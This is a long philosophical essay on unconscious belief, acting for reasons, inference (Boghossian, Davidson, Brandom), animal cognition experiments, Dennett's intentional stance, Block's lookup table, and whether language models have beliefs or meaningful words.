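Wakefield's case against Freud assumes that conscious thoughts are fully determinate. If Majeed is right that indeterminacy extends to conscious thoughts, Freud can accept some indeterminacy in unconscious thoughts and still claim that the two kinds of thought are alike.

Philosophers who make content depend on consciousness therefore disagree with those who do not on two questions. The first is whether a state's role, including its links with perception and action, can make its content determinate. A state's role can distinguish a brother from a donor and water from H2O, but probably not a rabbit from its joined-up parts. The second question is whether content has to be determinate enough to make that last distinction. Searle, Wakefield and most defenders of phenomenal intentionality think it does, at least in conscious thought. Crane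 thinks unconscious beliefs can have much less determinate content.

Crane's standard seems better for unconscious states, since we ascribe them to explain what people do, and thinking about joined-up rabbit parts rather than rabbits has never changed anyone's behaviour. In a more practical case, the man's wife may wonder whether he thinks his brother persuaded their father or merely kept quiet while their father made a mistake. She can hope to find out if he would treat his brother differently in the two cases. Otherwise, his belief may not be definite enough for there to be an answer until he thinks about it consciously and makes up his mind.

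## Can someone have a reason without endorsing it?

If the resentful man believes that his brother talked their father into leaving him the house, he has a reason to be angry and to stay away at Christmas. But he denies the belief, so he would never give it as his reason. Whether he can have the reason anyway depends on what "having a reason" means. The possible meanings are easier to see in an example where nothing is repressed.

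Mina is at a party on an island. The last ferry home used to leave at seven but now leaves at six. That is a reason for her to leave by half past five, even if she has never heard of the change. When a friend mentions the new timetable, she can take that reason into account. She may still leave at five only because her former husband has just walked in. If she then tells her host that she has a ferry to catch, she is using the timetable to justify leaving, although it isn't why she is leaving.

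Having a belief is also different from having a reason. Mina might have read the new timetable that morning and believed it without realising that she would need the ferry, and so never connected it with when to leave the party. A person can also believe something without a good reason, like Davidson's young man who believes he has a well-turned calf because he wants one. The resentful man's belief would give him a reason to be angry, but he too may have no evidence that his brother said anything to their father.

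### What it takes to be moved

Davidson's theory of action explains the difference between Mina's reason and her excuse. Speaks (2004) explains in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that, for Davidson, a reason for acting consists of a favourable attitude, such as a desire, towards actions of a certain kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind. Mina wants to get home and believes that leaving now will get her there. She also wants to avoid her former husband and believes that leaving will achieve that too. Either pair would make leaving sensible, but on Davidson's view she acts on the pair that causes her to leave.

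Some of Davidson's opponents held that we explain an action by redescribing it, for example by calling Mina's departure an escape, and that a redescription does not name a cause. Davidson replied that people often redescribe things in terms of their causes. We can call a patient's pain the pain the dentist's drilling caused, but the pain and the drilling are still two events. His main argument was that nobody had a better explanation of the word "because" in "she left because he arrived". Those who reject his view therefore need to offer a better explanation, though the argument does not prove him right.

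Davidson thought people could act on a desire without approving of it. In his example, a man has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and finally gives in, without ever thinking it was worth doing.

But a suitable desire and belief can cause what someone does without being the reason they do it. Speaks quotes Davidson's example of a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens and the other man falls, but he did not let go for that reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. One proposal is that when someone acts for a reason, the desire and belief continue to guide the movement, which they don't do here. Philosophers still don't agree on what the right kind of causing is.

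The Christmas colds raise the same difficulty. Suppose the man's resentment upsets him every December, and the strain makes him more likely to fall ill. The resentment then causes the colds that keep him away from his brother, but he has not stayed away for a reason. Suppose instead that he had a slight cold and treated it as far more serious than he would before a fishing trip. His resentment would then be guiding what he did, though he might not notice.

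### Boghossian's taking condition

The philosopher Paul Boghossian thinks that forming a belief for a reason requires a kind of endorsement. In *What is inference?* (2012), he gives the example of someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained in the night and concludes that the streets are wet. He contrasts this with a habitual depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The depressive's first thought causes the second, but he does not infer the second from the first.

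Boghossian thinks that the depressive does not take his having fun to support the claim about suffering. Boghossian's "taking condition", quoted in *Against the Taking Condition* (McHugh and Way 2016), requires a person who infers something to take the premises to support the conclusion, and to draw the conclusion because of that. She can be wrong about the support, but if Boghossian is right, she cannot reason from a consideration without accepting, in some way, that it counts in favour of her conclusion.

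The condition is attractive partly because we hold people responsible for how they reason. Boghossian (2018) points out in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* that a person's digestion can be good or bad, but nobody blames her for it, because she does not control it. We do, however, tell people that they shouldn't have jumped to a conclusion. Boghossian thinks this makes sense only if inferring is something a person does with an aim and some view about how to achieve it.

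The condition also seems to explain why it is odd to say "It rained last night, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think they're wet." McHugh and Way reply that this is odd simply because the speaker is going against her own judgment. It is just as odd to say "The streets are wet, but I have no reason to think so." If this oddness showed that every belief requires a further belief that one has a reason for it, believing anything would require infinitely many beliefs.

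### The tortoise's regress

The best-known problem for the taking condition comes from Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but refuses to conclude that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets it to accept a further statement, that if the first two statements are true then the conclusion is true. The tortoise still does not draw the conclusion, so Achilles adds another statement, that if all three are true then the conclusion is true. Months later he is still adding statements to his notebook, and the tortoise reckons that they have reached a thousand and one steps.

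Achilles treats the link between premises and conclusion as another premise, but however many he adds, the tortoise still has to make the inference. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is just another belief, then someone who has that belief still has to infer the conclusion.

Boghossian distinguishes two regresses. The first concerns how a person comes to think that the premises support the conclusion. If she has to infer that they do, she needs an earlier inference, and so on. He answers that in basic cases she has an intuition, a vivid impression that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. She does not infer it, just as she does not infer that the sky looks blue.

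The second regress concerns how she uses this impression to reach the conclusion. Boghossian compares her to a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. The intention guides his shots without his having to reason from it. But Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, points out that to play a backhand, the player must also believe the ball is coming to his left. He combines this belief with his general intention and forms the intention to play a backhand now, which looks like a very fast inference.

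Boghossian answers the first regress better than the second, but his answer to the first weakens his case elsewhere. People can reject their intuitions, much as they can reject the impression that a stick half under water is bent. McHugh and Way therefore argue that if taking is only an intuition, it cannot explain why the remark about the rain is so odd, since denying what merely seems true is not odd.

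In *Inference and the taking condition*, Kietzmann suggests that taking is an aspect of believing and not a separate belief. This avoids adding a premise but makes the taking condition less demanding. Wright (2012) thinks Boghossian should drop the condition.

### Reasoning that the condition leaves out

Smithies argues that people can reason unconsciously, using the example of someone who goes to bed wondering how a friend will react to a forecast of rain and wakes up knowing that the friend will cancel their bike ride. Her knowledge depends on what she already knew about the forecast and her friend, although she did not consciously put the two together.

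Boghossian could say that she tacitly takes these facts to support her conclusion. He compares quick, unreflective inferences to unlocking a phone. People first learn the steps deliberately, then carry them out while thinking about other things, and recall the rule only when something goes wrong. This is a plausible description of a skill, but Smithies argues that tacitly taking facts to support a conclusion would have to be something like having a stored belief. Stored beliefs need justification, and Boghossian had introduced intuitions because they don't. Boghossian can avoid either the regress or the objection from unconscious reasoning, but it is hard to see how one kind of state could avoid both.

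The condition also seems to require the concept of support. Yet a toddler who hears the front door and says "Dada!" appears to be reasoning, and so does a dog that fetches its ball. Boghossian counts children as reasoners because he thinks they acquire a simple notion of one thing following from another by about age three or four. He excludes animals because he doubts that they control their thinking in the way that responsibility requires. Smithies replies that nobody holds toddlers or dogs responsible for their actions either, yet they do things for reasons.

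Some of this disagreement is about the word "inference". Boghossian says he wants to describe the kind of reasoning for which we can call people rational or irrational, and he allows that other processes may respond to content without being inferences in his sense. But the bike ride is a problem even on his own terms, because the person who wakes up knowing that her friend will cancel has a good reason for her belief.

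### Inferring without endorsing the step

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, propose a less demanding account. They give the example of someone so absorbed in reading Descartes that she does not consciously notice her front door open and shut. A moment later, she finds herself believing that her roommate is home. Her landlord is the one who usually comes in, so association alone would have made her think of him. But she knows that he is abroad, and she seems to have used that information.

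Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish an inference from an association by what would change each. Someone who learns that bananas are red will stop inferring that a thing is yellow because it is a banana. An association weakens only when a person repeatedly encounters one of the associated things without the other.

On their account, a person makes a "bare inferential transition" when her mind moves from one thought to another because of their logical form, following a rule built into the way her mind works. For instance, if she thinks "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the streets are wet", she will move to "the streets are wet" unless something interferes. She need not represent the rule or approve of it, so she avoids the tortoise's regress, in which each inference requires accepting a further premise.

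Sellars would probably object to the emphasis on form. He thought that "This is red, so it is coloured" was a good inference without any added premise. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think a person who takes that step either also uses the thought that red things are coloured or is following an association. These claims are compatible if Sellars's is about which inferences are correct and theirs is about how people make them. But their account would be wrong if someone took the step without using the extra thought and no amount of conditioning could stop her from taking it.

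Carlo Reverberi and colleagues (2012) showed people a statement of the form "If p, then q" for two and a half seconds, then flashed "p" for 50 milliseconds between masks. This made people readier for the conclusion "q". When the researchers flashed "q" instead, people were no readier for "p", which does not follow. If people had only linked the two ideas, we might have expected an effect in both directions. But links can also be stronger in one direction. For example, the alphabet is harder to say backwards than forwards. The participants had also consciously read the conditional first, so the experiment is at most evidence of one small unconscious step.

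Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also describe a logician who rejects the rule for concluding "q" from "p" and "if p, then q". Her mind still follows the rule. She thinks apples are red and red things are coloured, and comes to believe that apples are coloured, although she would tell her students that the step is invalid. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call an inference "rich" if the person is also disposed to endorse it, by thinking "apples are red, therefore they are coloured". The logician's inference is only "bare", but it is hard to deny that she believes the conclusion because of the premises.

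Their account does not cover when an inference justifies a belief or when we can blame someone for it, which was part of what interested Boghossian. But it describes what the resentful man may be doing when he hears his brother's good news as boasting. If he infers this partly from the belief that his brother is grasping, evidence of his brother's generosity should affect how he hears the next phone call. If only years of pleasant phone calls could change how he hears the news, his reaction is an association rather than an inference.

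### Huckleberry Finn

The hero of Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* disowns his reason for acting, whereas the logician disowns a step in her reasoning. Huck is a white boy travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that by helping Jim he is wronging Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never harmed him. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in and meets two armed men looking for runaways. When they ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck says white, then lets them think the man is his father and has smallpox. Afterwards Huck feels that he has done wrong.

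In 1974 the philosopher Jonathan Bennett described this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Huck can give arguments for handing Jim over but has only his feelings against it. Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck deserves more credit. Her central claim, according to *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue* (2007), is that people deserve praise when they respond to the features that make an action right, whatever they believe about the action. On her reading, Huck has come to see Jim as a fellow human being and helps him for that reason, although he would not accept that reason as a justification.

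Twain gives some support to both readings. Earlier in the journey, Huck tricks Jim into thinking he dreamt their separation in a fog, sees how much this hurt him, and apologises. This suggests that Huck already sees Jim as someone he can wrong. But Huck pities almost everyone, including a gang of murderers trapped on a wreck and the two swindlers who sold Jim. And when Jim says he might have his own children stolen out of slavery, Huck is shocked on behalf of their owner.

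Huck is probably responding more to Jim's friendship, and to what would happen to Jim if he were caught, than to Jim's right to be free. Those are still good reasons to help him. Bennett contrasts reasons and feelings too sharply, since a person can feel sympathy because someone is in danger, and the danger is a reason to help.

*Can there be 'unprincipled virtue'?* also objects that Arpaly confuses responding to a reason unknowingly with having an incomplete or provisional commitment to a principle. A later scene supports the objection. Huck writes to tell Miss Watson where Jim is, then remembers how Jim used to take Huck's turn on watch so that Huck could go on sleeping. He tears up the letter and decides he will go to hell.

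By then Huck knows what moves him. Unlike P.S., whose speaking hemisphere never saw the snow that explained his choice of a shovel, Huck could tell us about the nights on the raft. He even stands by his decision, though he still thinks it is wicked. His case shows that a person can act for a good reason without judging that it justifies the action, but it is weaker evidence that a person can act for a good reason without knowing what it is.

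### Commitments that nobody has acknowledged

Robert Brandom describes another way people can be answerable for something they have not endorsed. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he compares conversation to a game in which each player keeps score of the commitments everyone, including herself, has made.

Suppose Tom says that the corner shop is open every day of the year. This commits him to the claim that it is open on Christmas Day, whether or not he has thought about Christmas. He is entitled to his claim if he has good grounds for it, such as a notice on the door, and other people may then rely on his word. If he later says that the shop closes for Christmas, his commitments conflict, and he cannot be entitled to both.

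The players can keep different scores because they have different information. A neighbour who knows that the shopkeeper is getting married on the fourth of May will count Tom as committed to the claim that the shop will be open on the wedding day. Tom has never heard of the wedding, and would probably take back his claim if he had.

Brandom distinguishes two senses of "belief". In one sense, people believe what they acknowledge, which is roughly what they would sincerely assert. In the other, they also believe whatever follows from it, because they are committed to that too. McHugh and Way similarly say that believing something commits a person to many of its logical consequences, though she need not believe them all.

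The second sense allows for beliefs that a person has never avowed, but it doesn't cover Freud's cases. Freud wanted to explain dreams, symptoms and slips, and a commitment need not cause anything. For example, anyone who accepts the rules of arithmetic is committed to 7,919 being a prime number, but most people have never considered it, and the commitment has had no effect on their dreams or behavior.

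| | What makes it hers | Does it affect what she does? | What would be evidence of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A belief she acknowledges | She accepts it | Usually | Her sincere statement |
| A commitment she has not noticed | It follows from what she accepts | Not until she draws the conclusion or someone points it out | An argument from her other beliefs |
| An unconscious belief of the kind Freud described | It has a place in her mental life | Yes, according to Freud | A pattern in what she does, says or dreams |

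Commitments also don't cover some of the states that interested Freud. The resentful man says that his brother did nothing wrong, and nothing else he accepts implies that his brother talked their father into anything. He has therefore not undertaken the belief that his wife ascribes to him, and if he does have it, he has it because of what it does.

Brandom could reply that people undertake commitments by acting as well as by speaking. The man's wife could then keep score of his absences and sour remarks, and ascribe to him whatever belief makes best sense of them. But two reasons would each have made sense of Mina's behaviour at the party, and she left for only one of them. The wife likewise has to identify what is keeping her husband away, and she cannot do that from a record of his commitments alone.

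Brandom's distinction helps explain why the woman with the theatre tickets could accept Freud's interpretation and still be surprised by it. She already knew that she had married young and that Elise had become engaged at about the woman's present age. If she also thought that waiting would have brought her a better husband, she was close to being committed to the view that she had married too soon. Her agreement would then be reasonable even if she had never had the thought before, consciously or unconsciously.

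## Can animals and simple devices have beliefs?

Brandom's players take on commitments by making claims, but many things that respond to the world never claim anything. A thermostat turns on the heating when the temperature drops to 60°F. A trained parrot says "That's red" whenever someone shows it something red. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple. The dog doesn't see this and barks up the oak.

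In 1972 the philosopher Norman Malcolm told the story of the dog and thought it natural to say that the dog believes the cat is up the oak. If so, the dog has a false belief that it could never avow. Donald Davidson replied that the dog has no beliefs, because only creatures with language have them.

### Davidson on belief and language

One of Davidson's arguments is that we cannot say exactly what the dog believes. The oak may also be the oldest tree in sight, but it seems absurd to ask whether the dog thinks the cat is up the oldest tree. Couto (2022) gives the example of Fido, who wags his tail when his owner, the President of the United States, comes home. The belief that his owner is home would explain the wagging, but so would the belief that the President is in the White House. Davidson is also a holist about belief, so he holds that the dog would need many other beliefs about trees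 to believe that the cat is up the oak.

Behaviour can settle some of these questions. If Fido still wags his tail at the same man after the man leaves office, and ignores the next President, we have good reason to say Fido's belief is about his owner. Other questions may have no answer, but if Crane is right, the same is true of questions about many human beliefs. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, adds that the argument is invalid as it stands. Even if beliefs and sentences both have definite content, it doesn't follow that only creatures with sentences have beliefs.

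Davidson's main argument, as Roskies reconstructs it, has three premises:

1. A creature with any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature with the concept of belief has language.

It follows that a creature without language has no propositional attitudes. Davidson supported the second premise with the example of surprise. Someone who believes there is a coin in his pocket is surprised to find the pocket empty. Davidson thought this surprise requires the person to notice that his belief was false, and so to have a thought about that belief.

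For the third premise, Davidson relied on what he called triangulation. A child and a teacher both respond to a ball, and each also responds to the other's reactions. Davidson thought that this interaction makes the child's thought a thought about the ball, rather than about some other link in the causal chain between the ball and her brain. It also gives her the idea of a shared world that either of them could be wrong about. Roskies objects that nothing in this triangle requires speech. Two wolves hunting a deer also respond to both the deer and each other.

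Roskies argues that no single reading of "the concept of belief" makes both the second and third premises true. On a demanding reading, a creature has the concept only if it understands that others can represent the world falsely. Most children pass the standard tests of this at about four, but two-year-olds already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", so they have beliefs without the concept, which would make the second premise false. Some experiments suggest that babies understand false beliefs much earlier. If they are right, the second premise may still be true, but the third is false because the babies cannot yet talk.

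On a less demanding reading, a creature only needs to register that the world can differ from how it takes the world to be. Karen Wynn (1992) showed five-month-old babies a toy, put it behind a screen, and then added a second toy behind it. When she lowered the screen, the babies looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. If they looked longer because they were surprised, then surprise does not require language.

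Davidson could answer that the babies registered a mismatch without thinking that they had been wrong. That may be true, but it makes his second premise less plausible, because the babies would have had an expectation and responded when it failed, without any concept of belief or error. Adults, too, usually respond to a failed expectation like this without thinking about their beliefs, as when a woman in a hotel room reaches for the light switch, feels bare wall and tries the other side of the door. If the dog catches the cat's scent and runs over to the maple, it has corrected itself in the same way.

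Couto reads Davidson as arguing only that we could never confirm that an animal thinks. This reading avoids the claim that animals have no thoughts, but the argument still depends on there being no good evidence for ascribing one thought rather than another. Fido's behaviour towards the next President would be such evidence.

### What Brandom's parrot lacks

Brandom's standard is less demanding than having the concept of belief, but the trained parrot still fails it. *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism* compares a parrot that squawks "It's raining" and a thermostat with a lump of iron, which also sorts its surroundings into two kinds, by rusting in some and not in others. All three respond reliably but draw no conclusions. A person who reports that a ball is red knows that it isn't green, and would accept "It's scarlet" as a reason for calling it red. Brandom thinks that having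 a concept requires connections like these, so no creature could have only one concept.

This argument is convincing for a parrot with a single trick, but real parrots can do more. Irene Pepperberg taught Alex, an African grey, to name colours, shapes and materials. When she showed him two objects and asked what was the same about them, he could answer "colour" or "shape", which required him to compare them. But he did not defend his answers or ask her to defend hers.

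Brandom's requirement combines two separable abilities. The first is to let a state affect what else one expects and does. The second is to treat the state's consequences as something one ought to accept, and to criticise others who do not. The dog may have the first, since it does not search the hedge while it takes the cat to be up the oak. It lacks the second, which Brandom regards as part of the difference between sapience and mere sentience. A creature needs the second ability to make claims, but with only the first it could still have a state with content and act on it.

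### Sellars on animal representation

Sellars allowed for this possibility in *Mental events* (1981). He thought an animal's inner states represent its surroundings when they belong to a system the animal uses to map where things are, locate itself among them and guide its movements.

In *The Role of Picturing in Sellars's Practical Philosophy*, Koons and Sachs (2022) trace this idea to the psychologist Edward Tolman, who concluded from experiments with rats in mazes that they had learned a "cognitive map" and not just a series of turns. A map can represent a place as being a certain way without using words. On a road map, a circle's position shows where Urbana is, and its size shows the city's population. Similarly, a single state of a rat's brain might both pick out a corner of the maze and represent it as containing food.

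Sellars also allowed animals a primitive kind of inference, which he called Humean after David Hume, who explained much of our reasoning by habit. An animal that has often heard thunder after lightning expects thunder when it sees a flash. It moves from one representation to another, but does not represent the rule "Whenever there is lightning, there is thunder." Representing the rule would require logical vocabulary, such as "all", "if" and "not", which Sellars reserved for more sophisticated systems like human language. A person who can state the rule can also discuss whether it is true. Koons and Sachs explain that only the environment can correct an animal's representations, whereas people can also correct one another.

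This seems a better account of the dog than Davidson's or Brandom's, because it explains how the dog could be wrong about the cat without being able to make a claim. But expecting thunder after lightning could be a mere association. If all animal inference were like this, animals could learn that one thing follows another, but could not combine two pieces of information to reach a new conclusion.

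### Experiments on exclusion

The ancient Stoic philosopher Chrysippus described a dog that was following a scent and came to a place where the road divided into three. The dog sniffed two of the roads, found nothing, and ran down the third without sniffing. It seems to have reasoned that its prey had taken one of the three roads, and that since the prey had not taken either of the first two, it must have taken the third.

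Josep Call (2004) tested this kind of reasoning with 30 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. He hid food in one of two cups. In the crucial condition he shook only the empty cup, which made no noise. As a group, the apes chose the other cup more often than chance, although they had neither seen nor heard the food. Control tests indicated that they were not just avoiding any cup that someone shook silently, and that they had not learned to choose this way during the study.

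An ape may still choose correctly without concluding that the food must be in the other cup. It may understand that the silent cup is empty, avoid it and take the only one left. Researchers can test this by hiding one piece of food in each of two pairs of cups and then showing that one cup is empty. An animal that only avoids the empty cup should choose equally among the other three, while one that reasons by exclusion should choose the empty cup's partner, the only cup certain to contain food.

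Pepperberg and colleagues (2019) found that Griffin, another African grey parrot, succeeded at this task, which two-and-a-half-year-old children had failed in an earlier study. But Griffin is only one bird, and he had spent years learning English words. Jan Engelmann and colleagues (2023) gave 16 chimpanzees several such tasks. With four cups, the chimpanzees chose the right one more often after seeing an empty cup than in a control condition. But they did no better than chance in a simpler task with three cups, where one cup certainly held food and the other two had one piece between them. The researchers considered their results somewhat ambiguous. So there is good evidence that apes use information about an empty cup to find food, but weaker evidence that they understand that another cup must therefore contain it.

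Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues (2025) tested whether chimpanzees would change their minds by giving them evidence that food was in one box, letting them choose, and then giving them evidence for another box. The chimpanzees tended to switch when the new evidence was stronger and to keep their first choice when it was weaker. They also took account of discoveries that undermined earlier evidence, such as that a stone had made a rattling noise. The first result could mean only that some cues attract chimpanzees more than others, but an association between rattling and food does not easily explain the second, because the noise was the same and only its significance had changed. A chimpanzee can apparently respond to the loss of its evidence even if it has no word for "evidence" or "mistake".

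### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, starts from why it is useful to ascribe beliefs. He describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its composition and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as intended, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it has had the chance to learn, and what it ought to want, given its needs. Then we predict that it will do what its beliefs suggest will satisfy its desires.

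Suppose Mrs Gardner answers the telephone and says, "You're coming home early? And bringing the boss to dinner?" She asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine. Anyone listening can predict that within an hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A physicist who knew the position of every particle could make the same prediction, but only by calculating every turn and traffic delay on the way.

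For Dennett, a believer is any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail by attributing beliefs and desires to it, and its beliefs are those in the most predictive interpretation. This is a form of interpretationism, the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict and make sense of its behaviour. Davidson was also an interpretationist, but he did not extend the method to creatures without language.

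The intentional stance seems to let us attribute beliefs to far too many things. We can say that a thermostat turns on the boiler because it believes the room is too cold and wants it to be warmer, or that a clam keeps its shell closed because it believes there is danger nearby. Even a lectern behaves as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put and invented its beliefs to fit.

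An engineer can predict what a thermostat will do without mentioning beliefs, but this is not enough to exclude it as a believer, because Martians with perfect physics could predict our behavior in the same way. Dennett replies that such Martians would miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares in General Motors by telephone or in writing, and in many different words, with much the same effect on the market. Someone who described only the movements of the broker's fingers and vocal cords would not see what these actions have in common.

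*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett 1993) turns this reply into a condition that the thermostat fails. Bennett imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. This describes everything the creature does, so it adds nothing to say that it wants food and thinks food is near. Another animal digs, climbs, waits or gives chase in response to many different sights and smells. Each of these occasions is, or resembles, one on which the animal could do something to get food, and we need to mention what it wants and thinks to group them together. Including occasions that only resemble such opportunities allows for mistakes, such as snapping at a piece of bark that looks like a fly.

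Dennett also responds that the thermostat's beliefs would have hardly any content. If we attached the same mechanism to a float and a valve, it would control the level of water in a tank, so nothing in it is specifically about heat. He imagines improving it by giving it eyes that recognise shivering people, enough geography to know that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. As we add more, the device becomes harder to use for anything except keeping a room warm, and the content of its states becomes more definite.

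Bennett gives the better reason for denying that an ordinary thermostat has beliefs, since Dennett grants it beliefs, though with very little content. But Dennett's example shows why there need not be a sharp boundary. Each improvement to the thermostat gives its states more connections with one another and with the world, and no single improvement seems to turn a device without beliefs into one that has them.

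### Block's lookup table

Dennett and Bennett decide what a system believes mainly by looking at patterns in its behaviour. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine meant to show that such patterns are not enough. Programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one side talks sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the user replies, it searches for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.

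The machine can respond sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking. He compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block accepts that Martians might process information quite differently from us and still be intelligent. He argues only that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour does not involve intelligence.

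Suppose the machine prints "It's raining" and, when the user asks about the street, prints "It will be wet." A programmer inferred the second sentence from the first and stored it, so the machine makes no inference itself. Someone who believes that it is raining can combine that belief with whatever else she knows about streets, washing or cricket. The machine has no corresponding state, only a separate entry for each conversation.

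Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. One weakness is that it could not discuss news that broke after the programmers had finished. Block answers that an intelligent person, like Robinson Crusoe on his island, might be equally ignorant.

A defender of interpretationism can also reply that nobody could build the machine. If a user had just 1,000 possible remarks at each of ten turns, the programmers would need more than 10³⁰ replies. Anything that did converse so well would have to work in some other way, so its behaviour would still be good evidence of thought. This is a strong point about evidence, but it does not refute Block's conclusion. If the machine is even conceivable, having beliefs cannot consist only in behaving as if one had them, and an interpretation must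 also fit how the system produces its behaviour.

### How far each case qualifies

The criteria from earlier sections, together with the ability to combine information and to make claims, separate the cases.

| | Carries and uses information | Can be wrong | Combines information to reach something new | Can make and defend claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, to work one switch | Only by the standards of the people who use it | No | No |
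| Brandom's parrot | Yes, to produce one phrase | Yes, by its trainer's standards | No | No |
| Malcolm's dog | Yes, in many kinds of behaviour | Yes | Probably, in simple cases | No |
| Chimpanzees in the cup and box experiments | Yes | Yes, and they can correct themselves | Yes, though how far is unclear | No |
| Block's machine | Yes, about what the user has typed | Its sentences can be false, like a printed notice | No, the programmers did this | It only prints claims and defences that they wrote |

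A thermostat has a state that carries information and controls what it does, but that is not enough for belief. A trained parrot's phrase gives little more reason to attribute belief. A dog meets enough of the criteria to have beliefs, because the same state can make it bark, wait or jump, and a new scent can change that state. It doesn't have to avow its beliefs or have a concept of belief, and Boghossian's taking condition would exclude it only from a demanding kind of reasoning.

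A dog's beliefs are probably much less varied than ours. Wittgenstein said that a dog can believe its master is at the door, but asked whether it could also believe he will come the day after tomorrow. It is hard to think of anything a dog might do to express that belief. Other animals may be better at forming beliefs about the future. Caroline Raby and colleagues (2007) found that western scrub-jays stored more food in the evening in a place where they had learned to expect no breakfast. The jays may have believed they would get no breakfast there the next morning, or they may tend to store food in places where they have been hungry. To find out which, we would have to vary what the birds know and see what they do.

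## Do language models have beliefs?

Malcolm's dog probably has beliefs but cannot make claims. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can state that a bridge is closed, give its source and withdraw the statement if someone shows it a newer notice. But Block's machine could also print sensible replies, and it made no inferences. To judge whether a language model has beliefs, we therefore need to know how it produces its sentences.

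A language model is a neural network, which passes numbers through many layers of simple calculations that depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train the network to predict each next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text from the words before it. After each round of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make the right words more probable. Developers then use example conversations and people's ratings of replies to turn the network into a helpful assistant. When someone types "It's raining, so take an", the network converts each word into a long list of numbers. Each layer adjusts these lists based on the earlier words, and the network uses the last list to calculate how probable each possible next word is. A program picks one, perhaps "umbrella", adds it to the text and runs the network again. These lists of numbers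 are the network's internal activity, and they depend on the text, while the weights normally stay the same after training.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for treating the task that shaped a system as a full description of the system. Some critics reason this way when they conclude that a language model only predicts words because it was trained to predict them. By the same reasoning, a dog that barks up a tree is only reproducing, because natural selection rewarded only reproduction. Millière and Buckner add that language models do not work like Block's machine. The models memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity for this is limited, and they also write sentences that were not in the training text.

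A language model's words could have meaning without the model having beliefs, just as a printed notice has meaning but no mind. The model's internal states could also represent the world without being beliefs. A car's navigation system has states that represent roads, but few people would say it believes anything about them.

### Do the words mean anything?

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) argued in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* that a language model's words can have meaning because of their roles. "Perpetual motion machine" means something, although no such machine exists, because of its connections with other concepts, such as energy and friction. People rely on these connections when they write, so a network that learns to predict their writing can learn the connections too.

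On Sellars's account, a sentence's role includes more than its connections to other sentences. A text-only model can move from "It's raining" to "The street will be wet", but it cannot move from the sight of falling drops to "It's raining", or from "I'll take my umbrella" to taking one. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that many models now take in images as well as text, and Google's PaLM-E connected a language model to a robot arm that could pick up a bag of crisps on request. They also deny that representing something always requires direct contact with it. A barometer's reading can represent a coming storm even though neither causes the other, since a drop in air pressure causes both.

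Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need intentions behind them to have meaning. In their example, Sita sees a bat used for sport caught in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would say that her remark is false, even if everyone else can see what the object really is. What "bat" means here depends on what she intended. If a language model produces the same sentence without any intention, nothing determines which kind of bat the sentence is about.

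On their view, we supply the meaning of a language model's words ourselves, as we might if an ant's trail happened to form an English sentence. They call this "ersatz meaning" and agree that we can learn from it. For example, if someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot replies that a bat can, the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal because only that reading answers the question.

They make a related point against Piantadosi and Hill. A model may use the word "and" exactly as the rules of logic require, but an electrical circuit that switches on only when both its inputs are on fits the same rules. The rules give "and" its usual meaning only if the things it joins are already claims.

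The intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require need not be conscious, and the speaker need not be able to put them into words. It is enough that Sita's concept of the animal explains why she said "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have such intentions partly because the network represents "bat" by the same list of numbers in both senses, but this is true only of the list it starts with. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer then adjusts the list to the surrounding words, so "bat" produces different activity in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket.

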